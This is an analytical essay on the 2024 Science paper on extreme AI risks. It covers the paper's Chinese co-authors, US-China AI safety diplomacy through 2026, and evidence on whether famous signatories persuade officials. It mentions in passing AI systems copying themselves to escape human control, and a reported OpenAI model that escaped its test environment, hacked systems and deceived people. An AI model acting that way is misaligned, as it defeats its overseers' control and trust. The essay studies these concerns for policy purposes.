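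Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, cites the paper as one of several signs that elite Chinese scientists had started to worry about catastrophic risks. He pays most attention to Yao, whose word "carries significant weight" in academic and policy circles. He adds that company executives often dominate American debates about AI policy, whereas academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies. If he's right, a Tsinghua professor's signature is better evidence of where Chinese policy might go than a Berkeley professor's is for American policy. That is a more modest claim than the LessWrong commenter's, since it makes the signatures useful for predicting Chinese policy but not a step towards an agreement.

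### What Chinese readers were shown

Tsinghua presented the paper to Chinese readers as an achievement by eminent scholars. It headlined its translation with the news that its own Professor Xue had joined 25 experts in publishing a major article in *Science*. The introduction to the translation begins with the three Turing Award winners, then names Kahneman, Zhang and Xue, and lists the Tsinghua posts of Yao, Zhang and Xue. It leaves out Gao, who worked at another university. It doesn't describe the paper as an agreement between China and the West. Universities everywhere promote their own staff on their websites, so this doesn't mean that Tsinghua was hiding the paper's international side, but Chinese readers would have had to infer the diplomatic message from the names.

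Two small changes in the translation affect that message. In the English abstract, Bengio and colleagues write that "researchers have warned of extreme risks from AI". The Chinese version adds a word meaning "all", which makes researchers appear unanimous. The authors also wanted national institutions able to address "international race dynamics", which they considered a danger. In Chinese this became coping with "international competition" in AI, which a reader could see as something for China to win. The translators kept the rest of the sentence, on international agreements and partnerships, which preserves the general meaning.

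Beyond Tsinghua, Chinese coverage of the paper is hard to find. Chinese coverage of other Western writing on AI safety is better documented. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. About 85% reported the essays neutrally. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". The study's author thought individual writers and editors had probably made these choices on their own initiative.

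The *Science* paper names no country as an adversary, perhaps partly because it had Chinese co-authors, so a Chinese editor would have had much less to remove. But the four essays found large audiences without Chinese co-authors. Two of them, *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, probably passed a million Chinese readers, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese names evidently weren't necessary for a text on AI risk to be read in China, at least by people who follow technology. They may matter more to officials, but no comparable study has looked at what officials read.

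### What governments made of it

No government official seems to have publicly cited the joint authorship as a reason to cooperate. The obvious occasion to do so was the Bletchley summit, held about a week after the paper's first version came out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes "fierce opposition" to Britain's decision to invite China. A British minister could have answered critics by pointing out that well-connected Chinese academics had just signed the paper, but there is no record of anyone doing so. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said after the summit that he was "pleased" China had taken part, but he was referring to China's government and its signature on the Bletchley Declaration, as Concordia AI reported. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister at the summit, cited Beijing's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

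The British government asked Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, on which Yao and Zhang served as senior advisers, according to Sheehan. It may have chosen all three for the same reasons that the paper's organisers wanted them, mainly their scientific standing and international contacts.

### Do both sides mean the same thing by "safety"?

The most detailed sceptical argument was published by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. Its researcher Alex Colville disputes the belief that Chinese and Western views on AI safety are converging, though he doesn't discuss the *Science* paper. He attributes that belief to Sheehan and Scott Singer, both of Carnegie, and to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

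Colville begins with an AI safety pledge that Chinese technology companies signed in December 2024, which Singer considered evidence of a surprising consensus. Three months later, the Cyberspace Administration of China released standards for generative AI that require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the standards' list of risks. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research as a possible form of extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards.

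This overlap is the most damaging part of the case. Many of the same companies signed the pledge and wrote the standards, so outsiders can't assume that the word "safety" in the pledge excludes political control. Colville also tested three Chinese chatbots by asking for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two produced praise for the government's work on preserving culture but no programmes, while the third mixed its recommendations with official ones. He adds that AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk. On this view, some of what Beijing calls AI safety increases one of the dangers described in the *Science* paper, which warns of mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance.

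The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, but this ambiguity is a bigger problem for a short pledge than for a four-page paper. The four Chinese academics signed an English text that names specific dangers, including AI systems that copy themselves to avoid human control and help people make biological weapons, so they can't have thought it was only about censoring chatbots. The ambiguity becomes a problem again when officials read the Chinese version.

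There is also evidence that Beijing sometimes uses the word to include large-scale physical dangers. In the decision of their July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan notes that this call comes after food safety, drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on public safety, while the decision covers AI-generated content in a separate section. He is confident that the leaders didn't mean content here, but unsure which dangers they did mean. Colville's article, published a year later, doesn't answer this point. Sheehan and Colville could both be right, because a government can worry about engineered diseases and about dissent.

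Chinese practice has also changed, though not by much. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute and studied many of the same risks as American and British evaluators. But the article describes Chinese risk evaluation as far less developed than Western evaluation, and says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance among other signatories was also patchy. Colville thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, but he wants them to stop assuming that people who use the same terms share the same values.

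### Competition and the American objections

People who agree on what AI safety means may still disagree on how much priority it deserves. Sheehan, who accepts that the Chinese scientists are sincere, concluded in 2024 that China's leaders were worried about AI safety, but at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. Policy advisers often repeated a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Sheehan considered binding agreements on advanced AI a long shot, since both countries had good reason to distrust each other. But both seemed closer than before to recognising a common threat, which he thought they would have to do before any technical cooperation.

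American opponents of cooperation go further, though none of them seems to have singled out this paper. One objection is that safety research can have military or other dangerous uses. To test whether a model can help design a pathogen, researchers have to learn a good deal about how it might do so, and they may not want to share that with a rival. Singer and colleagues describe American policymakers who doubt that technical cooperation is wise for this reason. They also describe proposed legislation to restrict joint AI research with China. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The next month, the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts trade in technology with organisations the government considers a security risk.

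Critics could add that an agreement would constrain the two countries unequally. Courts, reporters and outspoken employees scrutinize American companies, so outsiders would probably notice a broken promise. A Chinese laboratory could break one quietly, and a Tsinghua professor would have no power to stop it. Bengio and colleagues don't explain how either country would verify the other's compliance, which is a gap in a paper that asks governments to be ready to halt the development of powerful systems.

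Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, replies to objections like these by asking for much less than a treaty. He wants each country to make its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and scientists would still meet to exchange some testing methods and explain their rules. He argues that the United States should want even an adversary to have a technique that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Trust isn't required, because each side can usually tell from a long technical conversation whether the other has thought seriously about a risk. He would refuse to trade looser controls on computer chips for Chinese promises on safety, and would walk away if that trade were all Beijing wanted.

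This answers the worry about trust better than the worry about leaks. Nobody can measure in advance that a technique is 25% safer and 2% more capable, and Sheehan admits that testing for an ability can be hard to distinguish from building it. When the details are too risky, he suggests discussing broad approaches instead. The worry about leaks is a weak objection to the *Science* paper, because a published policy article contains no secrets. It applies to the joint technical work that the article's supporters hoped would follow.

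### The dialogues and China's safety network

The International Dialogues on AI Safety continued after Ditchley. They are unofficial talks between well-connected people who don't formally represent their governments. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. According to Sheehan, Yao signed again, and so did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. By including Zhang, the dialogues had brought in an AI developer's chief executive, which the *Science* paper's organisers had avoided.

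Chinese experts also began to want their own AI safety institute. At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had announced institutes, and other countries soon followed. In November 2024, an international network of these institutes held its first meeting, with ten members including Kenya and Singapore. DigiChina reported that China was not a member, though some Chinese experts attended. By then, several Chinese groups had made competing bids to become the national institute.

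The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Yao and Xue were among the speakers, and Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted the launch. CnAISDA links eight existing institutions in a network, so the government didn't have to choose one of them. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, became its main public champion. According to Singer and colleagues, its chief purpose is to represent China abroad. By mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name puts development first.

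The document that CnAISDA presented at its launch partly overlaps with the *Science* paper. It calls for countries to invest more in safety research, without naming a share of the budget, and for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text, which Singer and colleagues reprint, calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Neither version includes the paper's more demanding proposals, such as licences for the most capable systems and outside auditors inside companies.

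In their follow-up article for AI Frontiers, the same researchers wrote that the network had "so far taken little substantive action". It had gained some standing, though. An official from China's main economic planning agency had publicly confirmed the government's backing, and Chinese companies had repeated their safety commitments under the network's name. DeepSeek, which had signed the first time, was missing from the second round.

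In April 2026, Xue spoke on Senator Sanders's panel, which extended the contact to an American legislator. The other Chinese speaker was Yi Zeng, who signed the Ditchley statement but not the *Science* paper. According to AI Frontiers, a prominent Chinese commentary carried by several websites stressed Sanders's fears about existential risk and his proposal for a treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. So by 2026 such contact was reaching audiences in both countries, although Sanders did not speak for the US government.

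### Talks between the two governments

Official talks on AI had begun before any of this reached a senator. American and Chinese diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024, the month *Science* published the paper. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president, mainly because it lacked people with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models.

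Presidents Trump and Xi restarted the process at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. A month later, Beijing had announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at that summit, although analysts welcomed the new working groups.

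China calls the US-China talks an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, the term it now prefers. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

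The latest step came when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But he also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the Shenzhen gathering the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

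This is roughly the pattern Sheehan predicted, with narrow cooperation alongside intense competition. It falls far short of the licensing and mandatory safety cases that "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for. The two governments have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other, and to keep people involved in military decisions.

### Did the paper lead to any of this?

Published accounts attribute these events to other causes. The table shows which of the paper's 25 authors took part in each step and, according to those accounts, how the step originated.

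| Step | Authors of the paper involved | Origin according to published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Yao and others | Second in the series that began at Ditchley |
| International AI safety report, first released May 2024 | Bengio, Mindermann, Yao, Zhang | The British government's wish for a shared account of the evidence |
| CnAISDA, February 2025 | Yao, Xue | Bletchley, the foreign safety institutes, and China's wish to take part |
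| Sanders panel, April 2026 | Xue | The senator's concern about existential risk |
| US–China AI dialogue, from May 2026 | None named | Agreement between the two presidents, and trade negotiations |

The history of CnAISDA is the best test, because two of the paper's authors are among the network's leading figures and because Singer and colleagues based their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They trace its international origins to Bletchley, and also credit the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Ditchley meeting. They mention the *Science* paper only in their profile of Xue, as an example of his public concern about AI. They also write that including senior Chinese figures in international "forums and publications" helped to make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. The paper is one such publication, so it may have helped a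 little, but if their interviewees had thought it was important, it would probably have featured in the main account.

The paper appeared too late to have influenced some of the diplomacy on AI safety. Sheehan writes that Beijing began to issue clearer statements on AI safety as elite scientists warned of the risks. The first statement he mentions, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, slightly predates the first version of the paper, so the paper couldn't have influenced it, though the scientists may well have done so through their advisory work. The *Science* version couldn't have prompted the Geneva talks either, because the governments must have been planning them for some time before May 2024.

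A shared cause explains the rest more simply. A few people, including Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and Xue, had the standing and contacts to write joint papers, convene meetings and advise governments, and they did several of these things within about two years. Their activities would have clustered together even if none had led to another. The dialogues and CnAISDA would probably have happened without the paper, since the people and their motives would still have been there. The 2026 talks are even less closely connected to the paper, because finance and trade officials ran them.

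By signing the paper and keeping their posts, Yao and Xue may have shown colleagues in China that it was safe to warn of human extinction alongside foreigners, though this effect would be hard to detect. The paper was not the first such example, since Zeng and other Chinese academics had signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, five months before the paper's first version.

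## Do famous names change what readers believe?

Soon after the *Science* paper came out, a LessWrong user recommended it and noted its "very respectable cast of authors". The user added that the names shouldn't affect anyone's view of whether the claims were true, but would affect how some audiences, such as policymakers, interpreted the piece.

Nobody seems to have tested that prediction on this paper's author list. Experiments with other texts suggest that a famous name can greatly improve a paper's reception among fellow researchers, but that who delivers a message has much less effect on what the public believes about AI. Very few of these experiments studied officials.

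### A Nobel laureate's name on a manuscript

The best evidence that names matter comes from peer review. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics with Kahneman, and his work had been cited about 54,000 times. Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at Chapman University, so reviewers couldn't be reacting to a more famous employer.

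A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some received a manuscript with only Smith's name on it, some with only Inoua's, and some with no name. The main comparison covers 313 reviews by people whose invitations named no author, so Smith's fame couldn't affect who agreed to review it. The table shows what those reviewers recommended.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
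|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper better marks on all six questions about its quality, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which people who admire someone's earlier work assume that the new work is good too. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith; 39% of those who replied agreed, compared with 31% when it named nobody.

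These reviewers were researchers who could read the whole paper. An official reading about AI usually knows less about the subject and has less time, so might rely on names even more. But the reviewers only had to judge a paper's quality, not change their minds about a danger or vote for a law. Smith was also writing about economics, the subject of his prize, while the *Science* paper's most famous authors were asking readers to trust them on regulation as well as computing.

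Compared with no name at all, Inoua's name raised rejections by 17 percentage points, while Smith's lowered them by 26, so an unknown name hurt the paper's chances, though less than a famous one helped them. If policy articles work the same way, Brauner and Mindermann would have had a harder time getting the same text into *Science* by themselves. If the journal's reviewers could see the 25 names, peer review was a less independent check on the paper than readers might assume.

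### Telling people that experts agree

A long author list also implies that experts agree. Psychologists have tested messages about expert agreement mostly on climate change, and found that they change what people think experts believe much more than what people believe themselves.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied 10,527 people in the largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Some of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Compared with a control group, these readers' estimates of scientific agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations, but their own beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the message would give the higher estimate of scientific agreement about 63% of the time,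 but would hold the stronger belief in climate change only 52 or 53% of the time, where 50% means no effect.

The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Some participants also read that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, but this had no additional effect. A later review, *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), concludes that consensus messages do raise support for action, through small changes in belief and worry.

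The effect could be larger or smaller for AI than for climate change. Većkalov and colleagues found that the message worked better on people who hadn't heard it before, and many officials have probably heard less about AI risk than about climate change. It also worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists. But climate communicators can cite near-universal agreement in the published literature, whereas Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that there is a lack of consensus on managing AI's risks, and the organisers chose whom to invite. A careful reader ought to be moved less by "Twenty-five experts agree" than by "97% of experts agree".

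### Who delivers a warning about AI

Experiments on AI messages often vary the content but not the source. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, for example, researchers showed people headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, all in the style of the New York Times.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both the message and the messenger. They randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read about AI's benefits for the environment, its environmental costs, or nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 to 100. Reading about the costs lowered the rating by 28 points when the text came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Reading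 about the benefits raised it by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The messenger significantly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

This result seems to count against the theory behind the author list, but the two messengers differed little. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups got their information from scientists, one of them at second hand. The experiment also compared two professions rather than an obscure scientist with a famous one. Its results on policy are probably more relevant. The bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points on average, but raised their support for regulating AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. As with climate change, changing beliefs was easier than changing support for a policy.

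A less rigorous test did feature famous individuals. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans. In July 2026 the firm told participants that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August the firm dropped the three names and told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified.

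Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script as well, so the story's exact effect is unknown. Technology executives also aren't professors. Still, a real incident may well persuade people better than a list of worried experts. The *Science* paper, drafted in 2023, had no such incident to describe and had to rely more on argument and reputation.

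Appeals to agreement also did poorly in a test by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They gave 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which were the most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes. On jobs and children, messages that described a concrete risk beat those that appealed to consensus. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that well-known people's warnings since 2023 haven't mobilised the public, because Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. That is weak evidence against the *Science* paper, which was aimed at governments. (Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite it when they argue that the world needs policies to reduce AI's risks,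 so it does serve as an authority for people who are already worried.)

The organisers' decision to leave out company heads has somewhat better support. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The sources that others trusted included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, and international bodies. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for a communications blunder or fear marketing, because the company was weeks from selling shares to the public. Axios pointed out that Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20% chance of extinction. It is harder to dismiss a warning as marketing when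 it comes from a professor with no shares to sell.

Academic AI researchers may still start at a disadvantage. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference came from doubts about AI scientists' prudence, and Walter linked it to unease about unintended consequences, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless might take their warning more seriously, as a kind of admission, but might also be less willing to let them design the remedy.

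Two other experiments address a similar question but don't settle this one. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, the government and AI companies. About 106 people saw the post from each source, enough to detect a moderate difference but not one as small as the effects on climate beliefs. The questions covered trust, credibility and fear, but not support for any policy.

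Field randomly gave each AI expert in the 2025 survey one of four texts: a passage by Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Field described Russell's passage as coming from "a highly esteemed expert". Each author's name came with a different text, so a strong reaction to Russell's passage could have been a reaction to his argument rather than to his name.

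### When scientists take a political position

Readers can also lose trust in a well-known source when they dislike its message. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020, and Floyd Jiuyun Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) tested how reading about the endorsement affected trust in the journal. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reported that about 2,000 voters read about it and 2,000 others didn't. Trump supporters who read about it trusted *Nature* less and became less willing to read health information from the journal. They also lost some trust in scientists generally, but Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin note in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* that this fall was much smaller. There was little evidence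 that the endorsement had changed anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

Backing a candidate is much more partisan than asking governments to regulate AI, and the *Science* paper was its authors' opinion, not the journal's. AI also divides Americans less than many other subjects. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), who surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, concluded that it was not a polarised issue. But they found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. A legislator who strongly dislikes regulation might therefore think less of the paper's authors after reading it, without becoming more favourable to licensing.

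### Legislators and officials

The closest experiment to the *Science* paper's real audience is a study of American state legislators. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and the rest gave only background on the think tank. The researchers counted how often people in each office clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. Expert information raised this engagement by 28% over the background emails, and stories raised it by 34%. (These are relative increases. If 10 offices in 100 had responded to a background email, about 13 would have responded to the other two kinds.)

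Legislators' offices respond to expertise, but they respond at least as much to a good story. One of the stories, according to a summary on The Living Library, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff measured clicks, which show interest rather than agreement, and they varied the type of material, not the fame of the experts behind it.

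The general public's reaction is only a reasonable first guess at how officials would react. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, compared experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, and the two groups reacted differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this work in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. They warned that too few of the experiments had affected anyone to support a confident conclusion, since two groups that both ignore a message will look alike.

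At least one legislator has cited a list of names. In October 2025 an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could surpass all of humanity, until it was safe. Its signatories, reported by Nolan (2025) in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, were an even stranger mixture than the *Science* authors. Don Beyer, a member of the US Congress who signed it, said that policymakers must consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, in the newsletter thezvi. Since Beyer had signed the letter himself, the other names may not have changed his mind, but they gave him authorities to cite. That may be a large part of what eminent signatories do for politicians who already want to act, and experiments on persuasion wouldn't detect it.

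### Do a rival country's experts help?

No experiment seems to have tested whether Chinese co-authors make Western readers trust an AI warning more or less, and either effect is plausible. An American official who fears falling behind might be relieved that prominent Chinese academics also want strict rules. A more suspicious official might think that China's advisers would naturally want America to slow down.

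The focus groups are weak evidence that Chinese signatures could matter to some readers. Engagious found that some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The Chinese signatures are relevant to that worry, though four professors can't commit their government to anything. But in Schiff and Schiff's experiment, another story that drew legislators' interest was about growing competition between the United States and China. Mentioning China gets attention, and some of it may come from people who want the United States to race China.

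### When is it reasonable to defer?

Someone who can't check a claim can reasonably treat Hinton's opinion as evidence, even though the LessWrong user was right that a claim is no truer because Hinton makes it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will become very dangerous. She believes that an expert like Hinton would say so 80% of the time if it were true, and 40% of the time if it were false. When she hears that Hinton does say so, she should raise her estimate to about 46%.

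Twenty-four more signatures shouldn't each have the same effect. If she treated all 25 as equally strong and independent, each would double the odds, bringing them to more than 14 million to one in favour. That would be absurd, because many of the authors had worked together and the organisers had selected them. After the first few names, the rest should add little. If she could follow the whole argument and judge it herself, even Hinton's name should add little, because most of what made his opinion informative would be in the text. But the reviewers of Smith's paper had the argument in front of them, and the name still changed their verdict.

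Deferring to experts is easiest to defend where a whole discipline studies the question and has a record of getting it right. AI risk has no such discipline yet. Someone answering the question *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that it's unclear who the relevant experts are. Technical AI researchers may be the best choice, but their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast the whole field's direction or its effects on the world.

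How much confidence a legislator needs also depends on what the experts want her to do. The worry of two people who helped invent deep learning is a good reason to hold a hearing or commission a study, but a poor reason to accept the paper's figure for safety budgets or its case for licensing, which lie outside their expertise. Anyone who cites the author list to settle those questions is appealing to authority. Hadfield and Xue know more about regulation, but the legislator should still want to know their reasons as well as that they signed.

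### The experiment that would test the list

Huber and colleagues' method would suit the *Science* paper well. They showed one real author at a time, and so never had to invent a name. A researcher could give officials or legislative staff the same summary of the paper with a different selection of its real authors:

- no names
- Brauner and Mindermann with two of their less famous co-authors
- Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Song
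- Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang
- Bengio, Hinton, Harari and Kahneman

Each version with names lists four, so the length of the list couldn't explain a difference between them. Participants would say how likely they thought a loss of control was, whether they supported licensing, and whether they wanted a briefing. The version without names is essential because many people agree with such warnings anyway. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults on the one-sentence extinction statement in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it. The poll didn't vary the signatories, so it can't show how many would have agreed without them.

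Finding enough officials would be hard. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the largest one found on climate beliefs, a researcher would need nearly 1,600 people for each version. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 state legislators over a couple of years to brief them on randomly chosen bills. Researchers can reach far more offices by email, but then they mostly measure clicks. About 100 people per version would be enough, though, if names affected officials as strongly as Smith's name affected reviewers.

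## How do comparable articles in Science and Nature choose their authors?

Most features of the 2024 author list were fairly ordinary. Other groups that wrote for *Science* and *Nature* were about as large, had similar company ties and said just as little about whom they had invited. Including four Chinese authors was unusual for an article on AI, but biologists have put together similar lists more than once.

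### Five authors on a related subject

About six weeks before the paper on extreme AI risks came out, Science published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a three-page article about AI systems that nobody can test safely. It had only five authors, three of whom (Bengio, Hadfield and Stuart Russell) also signed the extreme-risks paper. Michael Cohen, a research fellow at Russell's centre in Berkeley, led the group, according to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). All five worked in Berkeley, Toronto or Montreal.

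The five wanted governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. The Science paper has a milder proposal, that governments be ready to license or halt such systems. So Bengio, Hadfield and Russell proposed a stronger remedy in the smaller group than they did with 22 other people. This would be expected if a large group settles on what everyone can accept. But the five-person article also had a narrower subject, and someone could consistently support both remedies.

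Scopus lists 232 citations for the larger Science paper and 32 for Cohen and colleagues. The names on the larger paper can't explain all of that difference, because it also covers far more topics, which gives people more reasons to cite it.

### Large AI articles without authors in mainland China

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in January 2026. It is about groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate with one another and pose as ordinary people. The 22 authors include psychologists, computer scientists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Dawn Song signed both this article and the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks, which is the first item in this article's reference list.

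Unlike the 2024 authors, Schroeder and colleagues explain the order of their names in a note. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, who come first and last, contributed equally, and the names from the third to the second-to-last are in alphabetical order. Readers can therefore tell who led the work and that the order of most of the other names isn't a ranking. The note doesn't describe how the two found their co-authors.

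The outsiders fit this article's subject better than Harari fitted that of the 2024 Science paper. Schroeder and colleagues discuss online manipulation in Philippine elections and coordinated harassment of journalists, and Ressa runs a news organisation in the Philippines. They also mention deepfakes in Taiwan's 2024 campaign, and one author, Audrey Tang, is listed under Taiwan's foreign ministry. Tang's affiliation probably made it very hard for anyone at a mainland Chinese university to sign the article, since Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory.

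In July 2025, *Science* published a broader article on evidence-based AI policy with 20 authors, again including Song. Eighteen worked mainly in the United States, one in Canada and one in France. The article had no Chinese co-author, but the group had some expertise on China because one member, Scott Singer, co-wrote the study of CnAISDA.

Eight of these 20 authors declared ties to companies, a slightly larger share than on the Science paper. One worked part-time at Meta, and another was executive chairman of the data company Databricks. But the article lists every author under an academic or research institution, with a note that they wrote in a personal capacity. Bengio and colleagues also listed people by their university posts, which is evidently normal in this section of the journal.

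The same group recommended that efforts to build scientific consensus on AI be broadly inclusive and involve experts who are free from undue coercion. These aims can conflict in the case of Chinese academics, because including them makes a group more inclusive but raises the question of how freely they can speak.

### How the mirror-life group came together

The fullest account of how organisers assembled such a group concerns a biology paper. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* against creating bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The 38 authors thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could make these bacteria, and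 recommended that nobody do so.

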